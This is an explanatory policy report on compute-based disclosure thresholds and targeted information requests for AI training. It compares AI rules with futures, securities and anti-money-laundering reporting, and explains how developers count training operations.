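# Disclosure thresholds and targeted information requests for AI training compute

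## What compute reporting is and what it is for

Under compute reporting, companies that build large artificial intelligence models must tell a government how much calculation goes into training them. The rule usually sets a threshold number of arithmetic operations, and a developer whose training exceeds it must file a report. "Compute" means this amount of calculation, though the word can also refer to the chips that perform it.

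Governments want these reports because a model in training is hard for outsiders to see. It has no customers yet, and the people who know about it work for the developer or for the company that rents out the chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say the purpose of compute rules is to let regulators see where large-scale harm might come from and to make companies put proper resources into understanding the risk.

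### How developers train a large model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into a prediction. Training changes the weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, which predicts each next word fragment. After every batch of predictions, the developer adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly more accurate.

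A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text and do little else. OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) was such a model, according to course slides from UCLA Anderson. For InstructGPT, in January 2022, OpenAI kept GPT-3's pretraining and added two more stages, and it did the same for ChatGPT that November. One stage is fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

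Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, used to take little compute compared with pretraining. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in most cases, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures are now out of date. SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone, with growing amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's data also suggest that post-training can produce gains without better pretraining. Three successive versions of its Claude Sonnet model (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's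 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

The timing of post-training is awkward for a reporting rule. A developer can train the same model further every few months. This is episodic training, and each episode can be small.

Distillation is a further complication. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the new model picks up much of what the existing one learned in expensive training, though its own training run can be small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counts distillation among several ways Chinese laboratories keep close behind American ones, and warns that people use the word loosely for very different things.

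### Operations, and how large 10^26 is

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, the computer's version of decimals, so the unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse, and the 2023 US executive order used both, setting one threshold for the total operations used to train a model and another for the speed of a computing cluster.

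Heim and Koessler use Nvidia's A100 chip as an example. It has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so one A100 running at full speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Extending this calculation helps show how large the numbers in the laws are.

| Total operations | A100 chips needed, at full speed for one year |
|---|---|
| 10^23 | about 10 |
| 10^25 | about 1,000 |
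| 10^26 | about 10,000 |

Chips never sustain their peak speed in real training, so real runs need more chips or more time than this, although newer, faster chips reduce the requirement. 10^26 is a thousand times 10^23. A group with ten chips could reach the smallest of the three totals in a year, while the largest takes an industrial-scale project.

### Why regulators count operations

A reporting rule needs a measure that is available early. Developers can estimate the total compute for a training run before the run begins because they have to reserve chips and money in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, contrasts compute with test results, which are available only after development, and with a model's effect on the world, which nobody can measure before release.

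*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that cutting-edge training costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware. A high reporting threshold therefore spares small companies and universities without exempting them by name.

Chips on this scale sit in data centres and are billed to someone, so training leaves records outside the developer's own files. Heim and Koessler think the firms that rent out chips could confirm a developer's usage without exposing its secrets. Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious, saying that outsiders may need to be able to monitor the chips a developer uses in order to check the total. Their caution seems better justified, because an invoice shows how many chips ran and for how long, but not whether they were training one model, training several, or answering customers' questions.

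The last reason is that compute is linked to what models can do. Models trained with more compute have tended to make smaller prediction errors, and models with smaller errors have tended to be more capable. The link is imprecise, and better algorithms keep weakening it. Even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and want it used only as an initial filter to help regulators decide where to look more closely. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic but reach a similar view. They think that if governments use compute thresholds at all, the best use is probably as an inexpensive first screen.

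### The rules so far

- **October 2023:** President Biden signs *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, with a reporting line at 10^26 operations.
- **June 2024:** The European Union adopts its AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order, as the White House confirmed in *House Document 119-28* (2025).
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a law on frontier developers with a line at 10^26.
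- **July 2026:** Members of both parties introduce the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, also with a line at 10^26.

The last of these is still a bill. In mid-September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its lead sponsor hoped for a hearing in November, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Meanwhile, the federal government relies on a newer executive order, number 14409, which expands voluntary oversight but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

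### What crossing the line sets off

A compute threshold triggers legal duties, and legislators can choose very different ones. A developer may have to report to a regulator, disclose information to the public, or test the model and perhaps withhold it. Strictly speaking, compute reporting is only the duty to report to a regulator. Most laws combine it with other duties, which makes arguments about "the threshold" hard to follow, because people who object to one duty often criticize the number that triggers all of them.

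The Biden order mainly required developers to inform the government. Those training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The EU AI Act requires more, and at a lower threshold. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and keep the model secure. The FRONTIER Act bill uses compute to decide which models count as frontier models, then sorts their developers by revenue and spending. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year, and the very largest would also be assessed by a licensed verification body.

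These duties differ most in what happens when they apply to a harmless model. A reporting threshold only requires the developer to fill in a form, while a threshold that restricts release delays a product. Publication also reveals information to competitors. A threshold too crude to justify holding a model back may therefore still justify a confidential filing, and a reporting threshold can reasonably be lower than a restricting one.

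### Four terms and one developer

A *disclosure threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a developer must report without being asked. For example, a rule might require any developer that completes a training run above 10^26 operations to report it within 30 days.

In January Halden finishes pretraining a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It then files the required report, giving the size and dates of the run. This is a *regular report*, meaning that the rule requires it on a fixed date or after a defined event, without an official having to request it.

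Halden also owns an older model, which it pretrained with 5 × 10^25 operations. In April, July and October it trains that model further with reinforcement learning, using 3 × 10^25 operations each time. In November it distils the January model into a small one, using 10^24 operations. None of these runs crosses the 10^26 threshold on its own, so Halden files nothing about them. The FRONTIER Act bill, however, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, so under it the older model passes the threshold in July, at 1.1 × 10^26. The distilled model stays far below the threshold either way, unless the rule also counts the operations used to train its teacher.

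Suppose the regulator hears that the older model has become much better at breaking into computer networks. The regulator writes to Halden and asks which runs have changed that model's weights since January, and how many operations each took. This is a *targeted information request*, a demand that a named person answer specified questions, whether or not anyone has crossed a threshold.

Some rules might give the regulator only a weaker power, the *follow-up question*, which it can send only to someone who has already filed a regular report. Halden filed in January, so the regulator can send it a follow-up question, though whether that question can cover the older model as well as the January run depends on the wording of the rule. Without the January run, Halden would never have filed. The regulator could then send it a targeted request but not a follow-up question, even though the older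 model and its new abilities would be the same.

### What slips past each instrument

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records for capability, Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's figures. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a rule relying on a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models. He said such a rule has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. His remarks appear in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

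A lower threshold would cover more models but require more filings. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold of 10^25 would still miss Halden's distilled model, which took a tenth of that compute. If developers alone decide whether a rule covers them, a regulator that receives no report also cannot tell a small developer from one that is ignoring the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning, because the regulated companies judged their own coverage and widespread "null compliance" followed.

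A regulator can send a targeted request about training runs below any disclosure threshold, but it must first choose a recipient and know roughly what to ask. The runs it most needs to ask about are the ones nobody has reported. Asking every developer about every run would amount to a disclosure threshold of zero, so the regulator needs a reason to ask a particular developer. Under the EU AI Act, that reason can come from a scientific panel, which can alert regulators to risky models that the numerical thresholds miss. It can also come from regular reports. If Halden's January filing named the data centre it used, and the owner's records showed the same chips still in use for Halden in April, the regulator would have a specific reason to ask Halden about the April work.

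## How financial regulators combine thresholds with requests

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of something, such as corn, on a later date at a price set today. Most people who trade corn futures never take delivery. They trade to profit from price changes or to protect themselves against them. A trader with enough contracts can distort the price, so the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), tracks who holds large positions. It sets a disclosure threshold for each contract and can demand further information by issuing a "special call".

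### How the CFTC finds large traders

The threshold varies by contract. The CFTC (2021) set it at 250 contracts for corn, 350 for crude oil and 2,000 for ten-year US Treasury notes, with 25 for any commodity not on its list. The CFTC's *Reporting levels* still listed the same numbers in May 2025. The CFTC considers how many contracts are open, how large traders' positions tend to be and, for physical goods, how much is available to deliver. California's SB 53, by contrast, applies the same threshold to every kind of AI model.

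The daily reports come from traders' brokers and from clearing firms, which settle trades with the exchange's clearing house, rather than from the traders themselves. At the close of each business day, the firm checks every customer's position. If a customer has reached the reporting level in any one delivery month, the firm reports all of that customer's positions in the commodity, including small ones in other months. The CFTC's *Reports by Reporting Markets, Futures Commission Merchants, Clearing Members, and Foreign Brokers* requires the report by 9 a.m. on the next business day. It also requires each firm to treat several accounts as one if the same person controls them or has a financial interest in them.

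Suppose one trader holds 800 corn contracts through three brokers.

| Broker | December corn | March corn | What the broker reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 40 | All 340 contracts |
| B | 200 | 0 | Nothing |
| C | 130 in each of two accounts | 0 | All 260 contracts |

Broker A reports the 40 March contracts because the December position is over the reporting level. Broker C reports because it has to add the two accounts together. Broker B has no reason to report because it cannot see the other brokers' records.

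When an account first crosses the reporting level, the broker also files a Form 102, which names the account's owner and the person who controls it. The CFTC can then require the trader to fill in a longer form, Form 40, about related accounts, the trader's business and any hedging. The CFTC's *Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024) explains that staff can add up one trader's positions across several brokers by matching Form 102 to the daily reports. In this example, they would count 600 contracts and miss the 200 at Broker B.

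The CFTC has two ways to detect gaps in its large-trader reports. Exchanges send it daily figures for every clearing firm, with the firm's own positions separate from its customers'. If a clearing firm carries many times the reporting level but reports few or no large traders, staff ask the exchange about it. The second check uses trading volume. Since a 2013 rule change, an account that trades 50 or more contracts in one day on one exchange also requires a Form 102, whatever it holds at the close. Earlier reporting rules were based on open positions, so someone who bought and sold thousands of contracts and finished the day with none did not count as large. If our trader bought all 200 contracts at Broker B in one day, and Broker B was a clearing firm, the broker would have to identify the account. The CFTC still would not receive the position every day, but it would know whom to ask about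 it.

The CFTC says the daily reports usually cover 70 to 90% of all open contracts in a market. Federal law forbids the agency from publishing an individual's positions except in limited circumstances, so the public gets only totals, in the weekly Commitments of Traders report. The agency plans to issue the report twice a week by the end of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC to Double Commitments of Traders Report Frequency by End of 2026* (2026).

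### Special calls

Some special calls can go only to traders who have crossed the threshold. Under the CFTC's *Information to be furnished by traders*, anyone who holds or has held a reportable position has one business day after a special call to submit a day-by-day account of positions and transactions. The CFTC's *Maintenance of books and records* also requires traders with reportable positions to keep records of their related dealings elsewhere, including private deals, trades on foreign exchanges and dealings in the physical commodity, and to hand over anything pertinent on request. These calls resemble what the previous section called follow-up questions, except that the first report came from the broker, not the trader.

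Other calls have no minimum size. The CFTC's *Special calls for information on controlled accounts from futures commission merchants* lets the agency require a broker to name everyone who controls trading in any customer's account. A companion rule, *Special calls for information on open contracts in accounts carried or introduced*, lets it ask about positions held on any dates it chooses. The CFTC could use that rule to find the 200 contracts at Broker B. These calls are targeted information requests in the full sense, but they go to the firms that handle the trades, so they depend on those firms keeping good records.

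The CFTC says that it makes special calls for large-trader data infrequently, and that they are most useful when someone trades through several firms and ordinary reports may be incomplete. In a 2007 notice, it nevertheless called the power an "essential element" of its market surveillance. The power can be essential even if it is rarely used, because firms must keep their records in order in case of a call and know that the regulator can check a suspicious gap within days.

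A request can also replace a standing duty. The rules for Form 40 require traders to keep their answers continuously up to date, which firms found burdensome. Since 2014 the CFTC has let them update their answers only when it makes a special call, usually every two or three years, according to Dechert's *CFTC Publishes Its 2026 Regulatory Priorities Agenda* (2026). The agency now plans to make this permanent.

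The CFTC made a larger change of the same kind in July 2026, for swaps. A swap is a private contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a price. The CFTC ended the daily and event-based position reports that dealers and clearing firms had filed on swaps in physical commodities, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update* (2026). It kept the recordkeeping duties and the special calls, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC ends large trader reporting for commodity swaps* (2026). Three trade associations had asked for the change in ISDA, FIA and SIFMA's *Sunset of Large Trader Reporting (LTR) for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026), arguing that other swap data already covered the same positions. The CFTC could drop the reports because it had this second source of data. A regulator of AI training that relied on requests alone would have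 no such source unless a law created one.

### The 2008 inquiry into swap dealers and index traders

In the summer of 2008, oil rose above $140 a barrel, and many members of Congress blamed financial investors. According to a CFTC staff report, pension funds and endowments had begun investing in commodity indexes, which track the prices of a basket of goods, over the previous two decades. Many of these investors made swaps with banks instead of buying futures themselves. The banks promised to pay them the return on the index and bought futures to cover that promise.

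The ordinary reports included the bank's futures but did not identify the pension fund whose swap the bank was hedging. They did not give the full size of the swaps either, because a dealer can offset customers' bets on rising prices against other customers' bets on falling prices and buy futures only for the difference. The public figures also classed banks as "commercial" traders, a category for businesses that use futures to manage a risk. An investor's bet on oil made through a bank therefore looked much like an airline's hedge against fuel prices.

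In June 2008 the CFTC issued a special call, sending 43 letters to 32 entities and their sub-entities, according to its *Release Number 5542-08* (2008). The recipients included dealers with a commodity index business, other large swap dealers and index funds. The CFTC asked each recipient for its total swap and index business, on and off the exchanges, and for a breakdown of its customers by type. The answers covered month-ends from December 2007 to June 2008. In testimony to the Senate, the CFTC said it had never before compelled a survey of off-exchange activity like this one.

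The agency had clarified its power to do so only the previous October. The CFTC's *Maintenance of Books, Records and Reports by Traders* (2007) stated that a trader with a reportable futures position must answer questions about its other positions in the same commodity, including private ones. The threshold determined who had to answer, but the questions could extend well beyond futures. The rule would not have covered a dealer that traded only swaps, because it would have had no reportable futures position.

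The CFTC acted on recipients' answers before its staff finished their work. On 18 July, in a notice in its *Commitments of Traders* (2008), it used them to move some energy positions out of the commercial category. In the full report, published in September, staff estimated that investors had about $200 billion in commodity indexes at the end of June, of which $161 billion related to markets the CFTC regulates. They also identified 18 noncommercial traders whose combined positions would have exceeded a trading limit or an exchange's review level if all the positions had been on an exchange.

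The value of index investment in US crude oil rose from about $39 billion to $51 billion in the first half of 2008, but the equivalent number of futures contracts fell from about 408,000 to 363,000, so the increase in value came entirely from the higher price. This is decent evidence against the claim that new index money pushed oil up in that period. It does not show what the price would have been without index investment, and the month-end figures omit changes within each month. The firms that received the CFTC's requests had also classified their own customers, and the CFTC had no earlier survey for comparison. In its press release, the CFTC called the results a "snapshot" of the best data then available.

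Lukken, the CFTC's acting chairman, told a House committee that the work had been a huge undertaking for the staff, although the letters went to only 32 entities. Recipients had to keep sending figures after the emergency ended, and by 2009 the one-off request had become a regular report, with the CFTC collecting figures within five business days of each month's end and publishing totals every quarter. In March 2009 the agency also used the findings to reopen a policy question, asking in its *Concept Release on Whether To Eliminate the Bona Fide Hedge Exemption* (2009) whether some swap dealers should lose an exemption from its trading limits.

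The CFTC's inquiry is a useful model for how an AI regulator could learn enough from a few large firms to design a better form. It is less helpful for finding unknown developers, because the CFTC already knew which firms to write to.

### Other ways to combine the two

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, divides the work differently. Its Rule 13h-1, adopted in 2011, defines a large trader as anyone whose trades reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. A large trader registers with the SEC on Form 13H, receives an identification number and gives that number to every broker they use. The brokers attach it to their records of the trader's transactions and send those records to the SEC on request.

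Under this design, the regulator learns only who has crossed the threshold and gets their trading data on request. A compute rule could work the same way. Halden, the developer in the earlier example, would register once and tag the records of every later run, however small, but send the details only if the regulator asked. That would cost less than filing a report on each run, and it would help with episodic training because the regulator could ask for all the runs on one model at once.

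Anti-money-laundering law addresses people who deliberately stay below a reporting threshold. US banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Some customers split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid the report. Congress made that a crime in 1986, and banks must add up each customer's cash transactions over the day.

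Banks also file suspicious activity reports, which depend more on judgement than on size. A bank that has reason to suspect a crime must usually tell FinCEN within 30 days if at least $5,000 is involved, and it must not tell the customer. The system's weakness is the number of reports it produces. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because a bank can get into trouble for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting an innocent one. The system would also be difficult to copy for AI because banks have decades of known cases to learn from, while nobody has a comparable record of what a suspicious training run looks like.

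A geographic targeting order is closer to a temporary threshold. It lets the Treasury impose extra reporting on businesses in a named area for up to 180 days, and it can be renewed. In January 2016 FinCEN used one to find out who was buying expensive homes through shell companies. It ordered title insurers to identify the people behind companies that bought homes without a mortgage for more than $3 million in Manhattan or $1 million in Miami-Dade County. In 2017 it reported that about 30% of the purchases involved someone already the subject of a suspicious activity report. FinCEN learned of this high share without first requiring every title insurer in the country to file reports.

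Lowering a threshold can also cause problems, even when the change is temporary. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200 instead of the usual $10,000. Businesses sued over the burden, and federal judges in Texas and California blocked the order for some of them. FinCEN raised the figure to $1,000 when it renewed the order in September.

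Location matters less for AI training because a developer can rent chips almost anywhere, so a regulator could target a type of training instead. It might lower the reporting threshold for six months, from 10^26 operations to 10^24, for models distilled from a system with dangerous hacking abilities. That would cover Halden's small model if Halden's total reached 10^24. The regulator would also learn how common such models are before anyone wrote a permanent rule.

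### What makes a position easy to report

Every standard corn contract on the Chicago exchange covers 5,000 bushels, so 300 contracts represent the same amount of corn whoever holds them. A regulator can add up training operations just as easily, but the total is a poorer guide to what it cares about. The same number of operations yields a more capable model as training methods improve, and two developers can disagree in good faith about which operations to include.

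Timing is harder because training has no equivalent of a futures market's daily close, when everyone measures positions. A developer decides for itself when a run is finished. A law could set a measurement date. If Halden had to total the training of each model on 31 December, its older model would come out at 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and Halden would have to report it. The model would have crossed 10^26 in July, though, so the regulator would learn of it more than five months late. More frequent dates would shorten the delay, but the rule would still need to specify which runs belong to which model.

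Brokers, clearing firms and exchanges each keep their own record of a futures position, and the CFTC compares these records. In AI, the nearest equivalent of brokers is cloud providers, but if a developer uses its own data centre, there may be no outside firm that knows how it used its chips.

There is also no known total for the compute that all developers use for training, so a regulator could receive fifty reports without knowing whether they covered nearly all large-scale training or half of it. Chip sales would give only a rough upper bound on that total, since much of the world's chip time goes to other work. The CFTC, by contrast, can tell what share of a market its reports cover because exchanges record exactly how many contracts are open.

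Grouping by ownership is the financial regulators' method that applies most easily to compute, since a compute rule can combine subsidiaries just as the CFTC combines related accounts. It is harder to apply when different companies train the same model in turn. If one company publishes a model's weights and another trains it further, no single owner has a record of all the training.

### When financial positions do not fit the rule

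The CFTC's history suggests that financial reporting, like AI reporting, can be untidy. The CFTC needed the 50-contract rule because closing positions revealed too little about people who traded within the day. Its daily reports still use an 80-character format from the 1980s, which cannot represent some newer kinds of options. It adopted a replacement in 2024, and the deadline for brokers to comply has been postponed to July 2027, according to CME Group's *Position Reporting Under CFTC Part 17*.

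The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 was a far more expensive example. Archegos invested Bill Hwang's personal fortune. US investors must disclose a holding of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares, but Archegos built most of its exposure with total return swaps. In these swaps, a bank pays the client any gain on a share, and the client pays the bank a fee and covers any loss. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, which makes it their legal owner. Archegos could therefore have enormous exposure to a company's share price without appearing in the ownership filings.

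US prosecutors said Archegos's positions grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion in a year. When several of its largest stocks fell, Archegos could not pay what it owed, and its banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

The swaps were in many ways easy to report, since they had a clear value every day, the banks kept careful records, and each bank knew its client. But each bank could see only its own swaps with the client, and no regulator was adding them up. The SEC's requirement to report such swaps to a central database took effect in November 2021, eight months after the collapse.

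Distillation creates a similar problem for a compute threshold. Archegos used a swap to get a shareholder's gains and losses without owning the shares that the ownership rule counted. A developer can likewise use distillation to produce a model without the large training run that a compute rule counts. In both cases, the regulator can accurately measure what the rule counts and still not learn what it wanted to know.

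Several banks asked Archegos about its positions elsewhere, but this did not protect them because its staff gave false answers, for which a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. The banks could not check those answers against one another's books. A regulator with the power to question all the banks could have done so if it had known in time that it needed to ask.

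## Counting the operations in a training run

An AI model's weights contain no record of how many operations were used to train it, so the developer has to work out the total. The developer can calculate it from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

### Counting from the model

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is multiplication of large grids of numbers. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same figure for finished models answering questions. This calculation is called the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction.

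Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights so that the prediction improves. It consists of two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how much each weight contributed to the error. The other finds how much the numbers entering each layer of the model contributed, so that the same work can continue in the layer before. Each takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, which brings the backward pass to four operations and the whole cycle to six:

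training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" here means weights. A model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 training tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Repeated text counts each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act, give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

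The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, in which many of the weights are divided among subnetworks, or "experts". Each token passes through only a few experts, and the others do no arithmetic for it. Suppose the model above had 10^12 parameters in total and each token used a fifth of them. Putting the full 10^12 into the formula would give 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is five times too high and would wrongly put the training run over a 10^26 threshold.

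Six operations per token is also too many for weights that the developer holds fixed while training the rest of the model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the figure for those weights at four in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, because the training run doesn't need to calculate how to change them. They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), but it gives their own views, not the Commission's.

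The formula leaves out the arithmetic a language model does to compare each token with others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the detailed calculation for training that mainly uses passages of more than 100,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning on long software tasks may be closer to that case than Llama's pretraining was.

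### Counting from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one chip would perform 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a researcher's guide to compute accounting. In real training runs, chips operate below peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for most language model training.

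A training run on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 500 hours (1.8 million seconds) performs 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the same total as in the first example. A developer that forgot utilisation and used the peak speed would get 9 × 10^25. Across the normal range of utilisation, the same chips could perform anywhere from 1.8 × 10^25 to 5.4 × 10^25 operations in 500 hours.

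In its *Issue Brief* of counting advice, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation. This gives a poor estimate but works well as a quick first check, because the result is an upper limit. If that limit is below the threshold, as 9 × 10^25 is for a threshold of 10^26, the developer does not need a better number.

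### Why honest counts differ

Erben and colleagues applied both methods to 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the results can differ by as much as a factor of two.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people define an operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction. Chip makers count this as two operations in their speed ratings, but some software that measures training counts it as one, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out. Under the second convention, the same example run has 1.8 × 10^25 operations instead of 3.6 × 10^25.

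Number precision causes more trouble. Developers can store each number in training with 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Fewer bits make the number less exact and the arithmetic faster, and each halving typically doubles a chip's peak speed. If utilisation stayed at 40%, the 50,000 chips would do the following in 500 hours:

| Number format | Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
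| 16-bit | 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 4-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 1.44 × 10^26 |

The extra operations are real, since the faster chips process more tokens or train a larger model. The developer will miscount them if it uses the speed rating for the wrong format. For example, multiplying the hours of an 8-bit run by the 16-bit speed gives half the true count. Many runs also mix formats, so each format's speed has to be multiplied by the hours spent in that format.

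Erben and colleagues reject counting a 4-bit operation as less than a 16-bit one, because a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. That is a fair reason for treating 32 and 16 bits alike, but a weaker one for treating 16 and 4 bits alike, since much more of each number is lost. Still, a discount for low precision would require a weight for each format, and developers would dispute the weights.

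Erben and colleagues suggest that BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions, could lower the number of operations per weight from 6 to 0.16. But they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the factor by which BitNet reduces energy use. Under their own principle of counting all operations equally, the additions should count in full, even though they use less energy.

Low-precision training can also use integers (whole numbers) instead of floating-point numbers. The Frontier Model Forum counts operations on both. If a threshold mentions only floating-point operations, a developer could argue that its integer arithmetic is exempt.

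The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the count from six operations per weight to eight, and the total in the example from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^25, without training the model any further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a developer declares 10^25 operations but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25.

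Hardware failures have a smaller effect. With 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. The developer then returns to the last saved copy of the weights and repeats the steps taken since. The chips' logs include the lost steps, but a formula that uses only the tokens behind the final weights omits them. During Llama 3's training, failures about every three hours lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%, so a regulator has little reason to dispute whether the lost steps count.

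A developer may also use chips of different speeds. If 30,000 of the 50,000 chips had a peak speed of 10^15 and the other 20,000 were newer ones with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15, the average would be 1.6 × 10^15 and the total 5.76 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to use this average, weighted by the number of chips of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

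### What the laws and the guidance settle

The EU AI Act states its threshold in floating-point operations and leaves the counting method to guidance. American texts tend to cover more types of operation. The FRONTIER Act bill, in the text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), covers "integer or floating-point operations", so developers cannot avoid the threshold by using integer arithmetic. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, all use a figure of 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

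None of these phrases specifies whether recomputed steps count, or whether a multiplication and its addition make one operation or two. Counting them as one could alone bring a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations below a 10^26 threshold. The FRONTIER Act bill does refer to technical specifications in a separate subsection, which is a sensible place for such rules. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the research institute MIRI, lists counting among the problems that need more work.

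The three main pieces of guidance agree on more than the laws do.

| | European Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues, for the JRC | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Either, or another the developer chooses | Both, with a preference for hardware | Either; the formula is more precise |
| Precision | All operations equal | All operations equal | All operations equal, including integers |
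| Recomputed steps | May be left out | Drop out if utilisation comes from tokens processed | Left out |
| Permitted inaccuracy | 30% of the reported estimate | Some margin, with no figure | Shortcuts that change the total by less than 5% |

The Frontier Model Forum's 5% limit applies to the operations a developer may leave out of its count. The simple formula missed about 6% for Llama 3.1, slightly over that limit. The Commission's 30% margin applies to the whole estimate, including uncertainty about a run that has not finished. The developer judges for itself whether it is within the margin, but has to document its assumptions.

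The disagreement over method is partly about who has to check the count. A developer knows its exact parameter and token counts, so the formula suits it. Erben and colleagues prefer to count chips and hours because outsiders can check them, and because developers guard a model's design more closely than the size of a cluster. They acknowledge that the hardware method cannot distinguish between techniques run on the same chips. If a law excluded some kinds of training from the total, a developer might have to run them on separate hardware to keep them out of the count.

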